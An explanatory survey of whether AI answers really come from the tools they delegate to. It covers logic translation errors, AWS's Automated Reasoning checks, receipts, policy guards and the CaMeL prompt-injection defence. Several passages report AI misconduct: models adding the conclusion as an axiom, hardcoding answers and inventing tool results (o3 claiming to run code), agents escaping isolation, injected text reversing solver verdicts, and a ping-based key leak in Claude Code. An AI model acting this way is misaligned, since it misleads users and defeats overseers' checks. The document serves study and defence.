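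The four outdated formulas also affect the main result. On the cases that use them, the larger model scored 36.5% by its own arithmetic and 90.0% with a program. Without those cases, its overall gain falls from 7.1 points to 3.4, with an interval of −2.1 to 9.8, which includes zero. An outdated formula tests arithmetic as well as a current one, but the evidence for a reliable gain depends heavily on these four calculators.

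### Kinds of translation error

Translation into logic can go wrong in more ways than translation into a formula with labelled inputs. "Every nurse is trained" becomes ∀x (N(x) → T(x)), or "for every person x, if x is a nurse, then x is trained". The table adapts the main error types from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) to this sentence.

| Error | Formula | What it means |
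|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | ∀x (T(x) → N(x)) | Everyone who is trained is a nurse |
| Wrong connective | ∀x (N(x) ∧ T(x)) | Everyone is a trained nurse |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (N(x) ∧ T(x)) | At least one nurse is trained |
| Wrong negation | ∀x (N(x) → ¬T(x)) | No nurse is trained |
| Wrong scope | (∀x N(x)) → (∀x T(x)) | If everyone is a nurse, everyone is trained |
| Dropped condition | ∀x T(x) | Everyone is trained |

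A model can also swap the people in a relation, writing "Ben supervises Ana" for "Ana supervises Ben". It can leave out a premise or add one that the text does not contain. If it adds T(Ben) when the premises already imply ¬T(Ben), the premises contradict each other, so standard logic allows a proof of any statement.

The effect of a translation error depends on whether it makes a statement too strong or too weak. If the premise "Every nurse is trained" becomes "Everyone is trained", a solver can prove that Ben, a receptionist, is trained, which doesn't follow from the original. If it becomes "At least one nurse is trained", the solver can't prove that Ana, a nurse, is trained, which does follow. Premises that are too strong therefore tend to produce confident wrong answers, and premises that are too weak tend to produce no answer. The effects are reversed for the conclusion, so weakening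 it tends to produce a confident wrong answer, as with the weakened version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Valid proofs from the wrong premises

Kim and colleagues looked for such errors in 303 logic problems. The task in each problem is to decide whether a conclusion follows from premises given in English. Two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the premises as axioms in the proof assistant Lean and tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. Because the models wrote the axioms, they could have made any proof succeed by adding a convenient one. The researchers counted a case as gaming when an unfaithful translation, whatever its cause, allowed a proof that a faithful one would not have.

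In the first set-up, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in one pass. Between 87% and 99% of the files compiled, meaning that Lean found no errors in them. A file can compile without containing a proof, so this figure is not a success rate for proofs. When the models were free to choose an answer, they reported "uncertain" on 27–43% of problems, and 94–98% of their definite answers were right. In other runs, the researchers told the models which answer to prove, and sometimes hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Even then, the models mostly reported failure when the requested answer was wrong.

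Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming here. They classified 124 wrong answers and judged the translation faithful in 95. Some of those errors came from the problems themselves, a few of which had contradictory premises. The hint may have had some effect, because 35% of wrong answers had unfaithful translations with it and 16% without it, but these percentages come from only 17 and 12 unfaithful translations.

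The second set-up separated translation from proof. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. In a new call, it received them along with the original text and an instruction to add a proof without changing anything. Over three runs of all 303 problems, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 that the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Ordinary software can easily detect these additions by comparing the two files. They may partly result from the design, which did not let the model correct a poor translation.

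DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors were in the first step, translation, where comparing files cannot reveal them. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The correct answer is yes, but a proof needs another rule linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the two as separate things, could not finish the proof, added the conclusion as an axiom and then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning had included a note that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

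Lean accepted DeepSeek-R1's proof and the answer was correct, despite a translation error that was also missed by the language model Kim and colleagues used to judge faithfulness. They manually checked 50 cases and found six subtle errors that this judge had missed. In one, "a design by Max" had become a design that Max adores. The number of such mistranslations is therefore unknown, particularly among correct answers, which the researchers only sampled. Separating the two steps also lowered accuracy, from 70–87% to 59–76%.

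### Ways to check a translation

Ordinary software can find some errors without interpreting the text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns written instructions for AI agents into access rules, then uses a program to check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Ramírez and Alvarez also link each fact and constraint to the words it came from, which helps to expose invented ones. But a rule can pass all these checks with a slightly wrong meaning, such as "more than 12 months" for "at least 12 months". The access-rule system relies on another language model to check that the meanings match.

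**Comparing several translations.** Several models can translate the same text, and a solver can then check whether their formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the solver returns a case in which one formula is true and the other false. For the two rules above, that case would be an employee with exactly 12 months of service, and a person can decide whether that employee should qualify. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) compares repeated translations this way to find hidden ambiguities in medical device requirements. Kim and colleagues saw similar disagreement between runs of a single model. In "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts", one run translated "someone" as at least one person and another as everyone.

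Agreement between translators is harder to interpret because, as with proof checkers, it is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Models that learned from similar text and read the same misleading sentence probably make some of the same mistakes.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model translate a legal rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver compared the two formulas. They tested 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Without repairs, 45–67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the subject. When a model located the faulty step and redid it, 79–86% passed.

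The check misses an error that appears in both formulas. Suppose the rule is "cyclists must use a light after dark" and the first translation drops "after dark". The English version becomes "cyclists must use a light", the second formula matches the first, and the solver correctly reports that they are equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues used another language model to compare the original rules with the English versions. Among rules that had passed the check, the model flagged about 16% of the English versions as contradicting the original or unrelated to it. Such flags were 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that had failed.

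Failing the check is also weak evidence of a bad translation, because the error may have occurred when translating back. One of the researchers read 25 translations without knowing the results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The rest each had one detail wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that the check rejects many good translations. The researchers call the method "heuristic, not a proof".

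**Testing on known cases.** An example with a known answer tests the formula, the inputs and the program together, but a poorly chosen example can miss errors. The 60-year-old man with a clearance of 80 is a poor test of the Cockcroft-Gault formula because his weight of 72 kg cancels the constant 72. A program that left out both would still return 80. If every test gives creatinine in mg/dL, the tests won't detect a missing unit conversion. The Olympic medals problem shows that even a correct answer can come from an unfaithful translation.

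**Human review.** A person who knows what the rule should mean can compare it with the formal version, as mathematicians do with the statement of a theorem. This works best when the formal version is short, but even short rules can be hard to read. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested how well people could review changes to cloud access policies. On the hardest part of the task, they were right 39% of the time, which rose to 93% when they had a readable summary of the requests that a policy allows. The tool that wrote the summaries first worked out the allowed requests exactly, then used a language model to simplify the result and rejected any simplification that strayed too far from it. Reviewers could therefore largely rely on the summary and concentrate on whether the policy was the one they wanted.

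### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, combines several of these methods in a commercial service called Automated Reasoning checks. Its customers use it to check a chatbot's answers against written policies, such as the rules for refunds or parental leave. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

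1. Language models translate the policy document into logical rules and a list of variables. The customer can review, test and correct the result.
2. For each question and answer, three language models separately translate the stated facts and the chatbot's claim, using the same variables.
3. A solver compares the three translations. By default, the service goes on only if all three agree.
4. The solver checks whether the claim follows from the facts and the policy. If it does, the service reports the answer as valid. Other possible results are that the claim contradicts the policy, or that it could be true or false depending on facts nobody has mentioned.

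Suppose the policy grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. If a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about leave and the chatbot answers yes, the answer is valid. AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that the service may make a mistake if the employee writes "2 years" and the variable's description doesn't specify months. This is the same problem as in the creatinine example, and the recommended fix is to include the unit and the conversion in the description.

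In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook, who works on the service at Amazon, says that it "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". The paper by An and colleagues, of whom Cook is one, gives a soundness of 99.4%. They tested the service on 563 questions with answers, three times each, and got these results:

| | Service reported "valid" | Service reported something else |
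|---|---|---|
| Answer was valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

The paper defines soundness as the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not false approvals, which is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. In logic, a sound system never proves anything false, so this definition is much weaker. A service that approved nothing would score 100%. The same table shows that 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18, and that the service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers.

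An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score better on their measure by withholding approval, and they report the other figures too. They chose the measure because customers asked how likely any given request is to produce a false approval, which is a reasonable question for a company that handles thousands of requests a day. A user who sees an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, and in this test the figure is 5.6%. That figure depends on the quality of the chatbot. If the service's error rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong if 95% of the chatbot's answers were valid, and about 11% if half were valid.

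Requiring three matching translations reduced false approvals from 27 to 10 but also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. Three language models that judged the answers directly, without any logic, approved 366 valid answers and 30 invalid ones, so 7.6% of their approvals were wrong. Most of the improvement in soundness therefore comes from approving fewer answers. One advantage these figures do not measure is that the solver identifies the rules behind each verdict, so a person can inspect them.

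The test could overstate or understate the service's accuracy. The researchers made most of the invalid answers by mechanically altering valid ones, for example by removing a condition, and a chatbot's real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch. The service also used policy translations that no one had reviewed. In a separate case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review eliminated the two false approvals and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44. But only about a third of the test cases were new to the reviewers, and 20 approvals without an error are too few to establish a low error rate.

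A "valid" result also covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may find this valid. It should list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, but it doesn't block anything, so the company using it has to check that list and decide what to do.

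AWS tells start-ups in a blog post that the service "never asserts something it cannot prove". AWS is more careful in the documentation, where it warns that the translation step may contain errors and promises a correct result only if the translation is correct. Both descriptions can be true, since a solver can prove a claim from a mistranslated policy. The ten false approvals are presumably of this kind. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) likewise notes that the quality of the results depends on how well customers define their policies.

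### Why nobody can prove that a translation is faithful

A proof connects formal statements to other formal statements. A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, and if the original is formal, such as a program or a database query, it may be possible to prove that a translation preserves its meaning. An English sentence is not a formal statement, so a proof cannot start from it. One could write the sentence's meaning as a formula and prove the translation equivalent to that, but the new formula would also be a translation that needs justification.

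*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a system that derives possible readings of a sentence from a linguistic analysis, then certifies a model's translation if it is logically equivalent to one of those readings. The certificate is sound only on the assumption that people would accept every derived reading. That assumption is easier to examine than a model's judgement of each sentence, because the system derives the readings by fixed rules. If a sentence has two acceptable readings, the system can still certify one when the speaker meant the other.

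An and colleagues' main example has this difficulty. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also pay up to half the price with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $0.60, but then the senior discount is only 25%. A tax of 10% "applies to the final expense". A senior has $35.40, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. Two language models that checked the answer agreed. The total without credits is $35.75, but the solver found that using credits brings it below $35.40. With the 25% discount and the fee, the price is $38.125. The senior buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, which comes to $32.125, or $35.34 with tax.

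This calculation applies the tax to what the senior spends. The policy could also mean a tax on the admission price, before any credits. The tax would then be $3.81, the total with credits would be $35.94, and the chatbot's answer would be correct after all. The solver's arithmetic is right under either reading, and only the park can decide which one it intended; more translations or a better solver would not settle it. The park could adopt the formal rules as its official policy, and then there would be no earlier text for them to misrepresent. But a model would still have to translate visitors' questions from ordinary language.

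## Whether the answer given is the tool's answer

Suppose the park decides how its tax works, the model translates the policy correctly and the solver computes the right price. The argument from delegation still needs its third premise, that the system gives the tool's answer. A model can substitute its own answer by solving the problem itself and writing the result into the program, by reporting a result without running the tool, or by changing the result after the tool returns it.

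### Solving the problem before the solver does

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. When the task is to translate a problem for a solver, the model only has to work out the translation in its trace. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found that models usually do more than translate. They gave three open models problems about scheduling meetings, planning itineraries, solving logic grids and stacking blocks. Each model had to write a program to find the solution, and its prompt included an instruction to leave the solving to the program.

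In one of the paper's examples, Ann, Bob and Cy have to sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A translation only has to state these rules. If the model tries Ann in chair 1 and then looks for a place for Bob, it is already solving the puzzle, which is the solver's job. Of 2,000 reasoning traces, 85% contained such reasoning, and it took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, these passages alone contained a complete answer. A language model did the labelling and agreed with a human on 94% of a small sample of paragraphs.

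Most of this work was redundant, because the program then computed the answer again. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) reused at least part of the trace's answer. The last column covers the cases where the trace's answer was wrong.

| What the program did | Programs | Correct despite a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| Printed the trace's answer (hardcoded) | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Searched with some of the trace's decisions already fixed | 88 | 1 of 13 |
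| Searched in a way chosen to reach the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searched independently | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

The zero follows almost by definition, since a program that prints a wrong answer is wrong. Hardcoding is dangerous because the output doesn't reveal it. In the 26 cases where the trace was right, the hardcoded program passed the test just as a real search would have. A user would reasonably assume that a solver had found the answer, when only the model's own reasoning supported it. Checking the answer against the constraints would expose an error, but a program that only prints an answer contains no constraints to check it against. Hardcoding was not widespread, however, since GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs while planning itineraries in Python.

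Warnings in the prompt reduced the solver-like share of the traces by about a quarter. They nearly eliminated the hardcoded itineraries, although some programs still followed an order of visits worked out in the trace. Hiding the values reduced solver-like tokens by 97%. In this version, the model saw placeholders, such as Person1 being free from T1 to T2, and the program received the actual names and times only when it ran. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 5.9).

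Placeholders also rule out hardcoding, because a model that doesn't know when anyone is free cannot write down the meeting time. Amonkar and colleagues tested them on two models and on the two of four problem sets whose values separate cleanly from their structure. With placeholders, one of the models wrote 54% more reasoning, at least partly to prepare the program for values it could not see.

### Reporting a result without running the tool

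In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model attributed the mistake to a copying error.

Newer models invent tool results less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when prompts called for a tool the model lacked, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often made up both the tool calls and their results.

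Models also invent results when the tool is available. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the model reported a tool's result although no tool had run. Much of the problem came from the surrounding software, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, then accepted the answer without making the call. This explains 462 of the 469 runs in which the commercial models called no tool. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Developers can therefore prevent many of these cases without changing the model, for example by cutting off its message once it has written a call.

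Readers had trouble noticing made-up answers. Because the simulated tools always return the same result for the same input, Gurram could recompute the correct results and compare them with the majority verdict of three human annotators. The two disagreed on 18 of 85 runs, and in eight of these the annotators had accepted a plausible answer from a model that had not run any tools. The annotators had only a description of each task to judge by, as users often do. A simple automatic score had the same flaw to a greater degree, rating Gemini-2.0-Flash correct on 63.4% of runs when the recomputed results supported only 5.6%.

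A model may also skip the tool without claiming to have used it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that needed a tool in fields such as finance and medicine. The tools returned values that differed from what a model was likely to remember, so that an answer from memory would stand out. Models failed to make a valid call in 12–29% of tasks. They called the tool but ignored its result in 0.7–30%, and added invented details in 0.1–2.4%. The best model, Grok-4.3, used the tool properly in 86.3% of tasks. The two Llama models ignored results in 11% and 30% of tasks, while no other model exceeded 5.5%. Real tools contradict a model's memory less often than these did, so ignoring a result would usually do less harm in practice.

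Some skipped calls reflect poor judgement about when a tool is needed. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) measures this need separately for each model, because a strong model can do sums that a weak one cannot. It counts both unnecessary and missing calls as mismatches. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made both mistakes, while several other models used a calculator for nearly every sum, including sums they could do without it. Unnecessary calls mostly waste time, but a missing call leaves the answer without the tool's guarantee.

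Models tend to call tools too rarely on medical calculations. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) reports that most models ran Python less than once per task on average, while Claude Opus 4.5 ran it almost four times. A system built for more frequent tool use performed better. For questions of a known type, developers can have the software run the calculator every time instead of letting the model decide.

### Receipts for tool calls

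The software that runs the tools knows which calls took place, so it can keep a record that the model cannot alter. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that uses such records to check a model's replies:

1. The model requests a call, and the software carries it out.
2. The software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and short fingerprints of the input and output.
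3. It signs the receipt with a code computed from these contents and a secret key. The model doesn't have the key, so it cannot forge a receipt.
4. The model writes its reply and tags each claim with the receipt that supports it.
5. A checker compares the claims with the receipts and shows the user how well the evidence supports them.

If an email search returned three messages from Alice and the reply mentions five, the checker finds the mismatch. If the reply says Alice seems worried, the checker labels the claim an inference, because the receipt can show only that her messages exist.

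Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated replies, two thirds of them with planted errors. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Looking up a receipt that doesn't exist always fails, so the checker presumably misses errors when it has to match ordinary prose to receipts. The tags help with this, but models supplied them only 85–92% of the time, and the system treats an untagged reply as unsupported. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than errors that models make on their own.

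In the published design, the signature covers the fingerprints, the tool's name and the time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts, which the checker compares with the reply. Anyone able to edit the stored receipts could change those fields without invalidating the signature. The software could prevent this by signing every field.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) applies receipts to actions. A separate process signs each receipt and records whether the tool rejected the call before running it or ran and failed. If a reply contains a claim of a change, such as a cancelled booking, the system looks for a matching receipt from the same turn before the reply reaches the user.

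A signature shows that a record has not changed since the software signed it, but not that the record was correct. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested a signature check on records that AI agents pass to one another. The check rejected all 171 records that the researchers altered after signing, but accepted all 129 that already contained an error when the software signed them.

### Reversing a correct verdict

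A receipt can accurately record a solver's verdict even when the model's reply gives the opposite conclusion. Huang and Deng measured how often this happens in five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each model received a small logical formula and the solver's verdict on it, which a separate check had confirmed. The model had to restate the verdict and give its conclusion.

In neutral conditions, only 4 of the models' 240 conclusions contradicted the verdict, all from Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then placed misleading text in the material that the models read along with the verdict, and the models reversed the conclusion in 61% of trials, ranging from 28% for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20b. A prompt that warned the models not to trust such text lowered the overall rate to 14%, but texts written with the warning in mind raised it to as much as 43%.

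In a separate test that pressured models to contradict the verdict, gpt-oss-20b never did so, while Llama-3.1-8B did 62% of the time. Resistance to one kind of influence therefore doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. The study included no frontier models, and its misleading texts came from a few templates, so the percentages may not carry over to current commercial systems. But greater ability may not solve the problem. Anthropic says that its much stronger Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do.

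Huang and Deng also prove which automatic checks can catch every reversal. In the earlier two-pump example, the solver returned "unsatisfiable", which meant that pump Y must be running. The table shows three possible replies and three checks.

| Model's reply | Is the restated verdict the solver's? | Does the conclusion fit the restated verdict? | Does the conclusion fit the solver's verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
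| Unsatisfiable, so Y must be running | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsatisfiable, so Y may be off | Yes | No | No |
| Satisfiable, so Y may be off | No | Yes | No |

The first check reads only the restated verdict, so it cannot distinguish the second reply from a faithful one. The second check misses the third reply, which is consistent but starts from the wrong verdict. To catch every reversal without rejecting any faithful reply, a single check has to compare the final conclusion with the solver's actual verdict. Running the first two checks together also works. Without the warning prompt, 57% of the reversals were of the second kind, so a monitor that checked only the restated verdict would have missed them.

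Making the full comparison requires software that can work out the right conclusion from the verdict. Such software can also print the conclusion itself, which Huang and Deng recommend. If the formula is faithful and the verdict is correct, the printed conclusion is correct whatever the model writes. The same approach works for a price, a dose or a sorted list, which a program can copy into a fixed template. It doesn't work for a summary of 20 search results, because no simple rule computes a good summary. Any explanation the model adds next to the printed conclusion is still unverified.

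### Accepting a faulty result

Printing the tool's output also passes on its mistakes. In one test in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table without any sign of an error. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. This answer meets the third premise, because it accurately reflects what the tool returned, but the first premise fails because the tool left out rows it should have returned.

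Kaynar and colleagues ran four models 2,100 times on tasks with a faulty tool. Between 6% and 26% of runs, depending on the model, ended in a confident wrong answer. Incomplete data led to such answers most often, in 38% of runs with that fault. This figure may understate the risk, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of those 307 runs. When the tool refused access, the rate was 13–15%, and the agents usually reported that they had no answer.

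The agents rarely questioned data that looked plausible. In 91% of runs where a tool returned incomplete or corrupted data, they repeated the call at most once. An instruction never to invent values helped with visible errors but not with incomplete data. The researchers also added a monitor, which used a stronger model to supervise the agent and ordinary code to compare the agent's answer with the tools' outputs. It reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for incomplete data, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows that arrived. If the tool also reported how many rows the full table has, a simple program could detect the missing rows.

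Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, likewise found that explicit error messages matter most. In their main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash always had to call a tool, and the tool never returned a usable value. The model either presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding one in 14.1% of cases. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blanked out.

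Requiring the model to begin its answer by stating whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every tool in the test failed, so a model that always reported failure would have had a perfect score. Before relying on this statement, a developer should measure how often it leads the model to reject good results.

Models may also favour a tool's output over their own knowledge too readily. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which a model already had the correct identifier, but a web search returned a wrong one. A second tool used the wrong identifier in a calculation, and the final answer was wrong. In Soni's test, by contrast, the model was supposed to prefer the tool's value to memory. The model needs some evidence of which outputs are reliable. A solver can supply a proof certificate, but a web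 search has nothing comparable.

### Multiplying along the chain

Four things have to go right for the tool's guarantee to reach the user. The model has to call the tool (C), the translation has to be faithful (F), the tool's verdict has to be correct (V), and the answer has to report that verdict correctly (R). The probability that all four hold is

P(C) × P(F given C) × P(V given C and F) × P(R given C, F and V)

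Soni's results supply realistic figures for the first and last factors. Grok-4.3 called the tool in 88.2% of tasks and used it properly in 86.3%, so it handled the result correctly in 86.3 / 88.2, or 97.9%, of the tasks where it made a call. Suppose that 90% of translations are faithful and that the tool is perfect. For 1,000 questions, this gives:

| Step | Success rate | Questions still on track |
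|---|---|---|
| The model calls the tool | 88.2% | 882 |
| The translation is faithful | 90% (assumed) | 794 |
| The verdict is correct | 100% (assumed) | 794 |
| The answer reports it correctly | 97.9% | 777 |

A perfect tool therefore guarantees the answer to only 777 of the 1,000 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B's rates in place of Grok's, the total falls to 426. A tool that failed once in 1,000 runs would change Grok's total by less than one question. Software that always ran the tool and printed its result would raise Grok's total to 900, and translation would then cause all the remaining errors. That estimate assumes the model would translate the questions it used to skip as accurately as the others, which may be too optimistic if it skipped the difficult ones.

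The formula is exact only if each step's success rate is measured on questions where all the earlier steps succeeded. In practice, researchers usually measure the steps in separate studies, and multiplying those rates assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose a system translates 90% of questions correctly and reports 90% of verdicts correctly. If the errors are independent, 81% of questions have no error. That share rises to 90% if both errors always occur on the same questions, and falls to 80% if they never do.

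Errors in the translation and the final answer are likely to be related, because the same model often writes both, and a confusing question or a misleading text can affect both. Amonkar and colleagues' results suggest a shared cause. Of the 84 programs that searched independently after a wrong trace, 37 reached exactly the same wrong answer as the trace. Unrelated errors would rarely match exactly. Most likely, the model misread the problem once and carried the mistake into both the trace and the program, although the labelling may also have missed some programs that copied part of the answer. Recomputing an answer is therefore weaker evidence than it appears when the same model wrote the program.

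An early mistake also makes later steps more likely to go wrong. In a second experiment, Gurram ran each task twice and changed one detail of the agent's first tool call in one of the runs, for example by asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong answers rose from 52% to 75%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose from 26% to 71%. The agents could have noticed the wrong detail and made the correct call, but in more than half of the cases that went from right to wrong, they never did. Gemini-2.0-Flash was almost unaffected, but only because it rarely ran a tool, so a test of that one step would have made it look robust.

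Errors can also cancel out. If a mistranslation turns a "yes" into a "no" and the model then reverses the tool's verdict, the user gets the right answer. The tool can also reach the right verdict from a bad translation, as in the Olympic medals problem. Overall accuracy can therefore exceed the share of questions on which every step worked, so a high score does not show that the tool's guarantee applies to the answers users got. To find out how often it did, developers have to run the same questions through the whole system and check each step as well as the final answer.

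## What tools change about guarantees of behaviour

A calculator can only return a wrong number, but a tool that sends email, transfers money or deletes files changes things outside the system. A harmful call to such a tool does its damage as soon as it runs, before anyone reads an answer. A system can therefore reach a correct answer and still act harmfully. For example, an assistant may correctly calculate what a customer is owed and then pay the money into the wrong account. It may also make a harmless mistake, such as getting the sum wrong in a draft that nobody sends.

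Tools give a model more ways to cause harm, but they also allow software to block harmful actions. The model only writes text requesting a tool call, and the ordinary software that carries out the call can apply rules to it first, whatever the model writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Such rules don't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, a behaviour that no small group of experts seems to control, at least in Mixtral.

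### Rules for an email assistant

Suppose a company gives an assistant tools for reading its user's mail, opening files and sending email. There is no tool for payments or deletion, so the assistant has no way to do either. The company's rule is that a confidential file may go only to people on that file's list of readers. When the user writes "send Bob the budget", the following happens:

1. The model requests a call that would send the budget to Bob's address.
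2. The software checks that this kind of call is permitted.
3. It looks up the budget's readers in the company's records.
4. If Bob is on the list, the software sends the email. If not, it blocks the call and can tell the model which rule the call broke.

The third step works only if the software ignores the model's statements about Bob. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks of this kind. The checks use only facts from tool results and the user's messages, and they take microseconds because they don't involve a language model.

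A rule about attachments wouldn't stop the assistant from copying the budget into the body of an email. The company could prevent this by treating everything the assistant writes after opening a confidential file as confidential. This is safe but blocks many harmless emails, so more refined systems track which data went into each message.

The software is guaranteed never to execute a call that the rule forbids, because email leaves only through step 4, and step 4 sends it only if the check succeeds. This argument doesn't depend on the model, so it holds even if the model is bad or has been manipulated. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard with rules written in Lean on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Agents built on small models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. When the guard gave them feedback, their success at the tasks did not change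 significantly.

The proof assumes that the model cannot tamper with the check and that every request passes through it. These assumptions can fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The rule itself may also be wrong. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it let the network command "ping" run without approval. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file that made the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it asked "ping" to look up. The keys leaked even though the software enforced its rule correctly. According to the position paper, verifying that a policy expresses what people intended is an open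 research problem.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that permitted calls serve the user. The assistant could send Bob last year's budget, or do nothing, without breaking the rule. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews research papers. Text in a paper could bias the agent towards a favourable review without causing any unauthorised calls.

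### CaMeL

An email assistant reads text from strangers, some of whom may be attackers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and plans the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but has no tools.

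*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a weakness that this approach leaves. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the model return a different address, so that the document goes to the attacker even though the plan is still right.

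CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. For a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and passes the tags on to any value computed from it. The address came from an email, so its tag marks it as untrusted.
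3. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule to the tagged values. Fetching the email is always allowed, but sending requires a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user.

Text in the email can change the address, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email as input.

### What CaMeL costs

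The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. It pairs tasks with attacks in 949 combinations. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare defences for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They ran the undefended model themselves but could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they report the figures from CaMeL's developers.

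| | Undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks solved under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The 29-point loss applies when there is no attack. Attacks disrupted the undefended model's work, so under attack it did no better than CaMeL.

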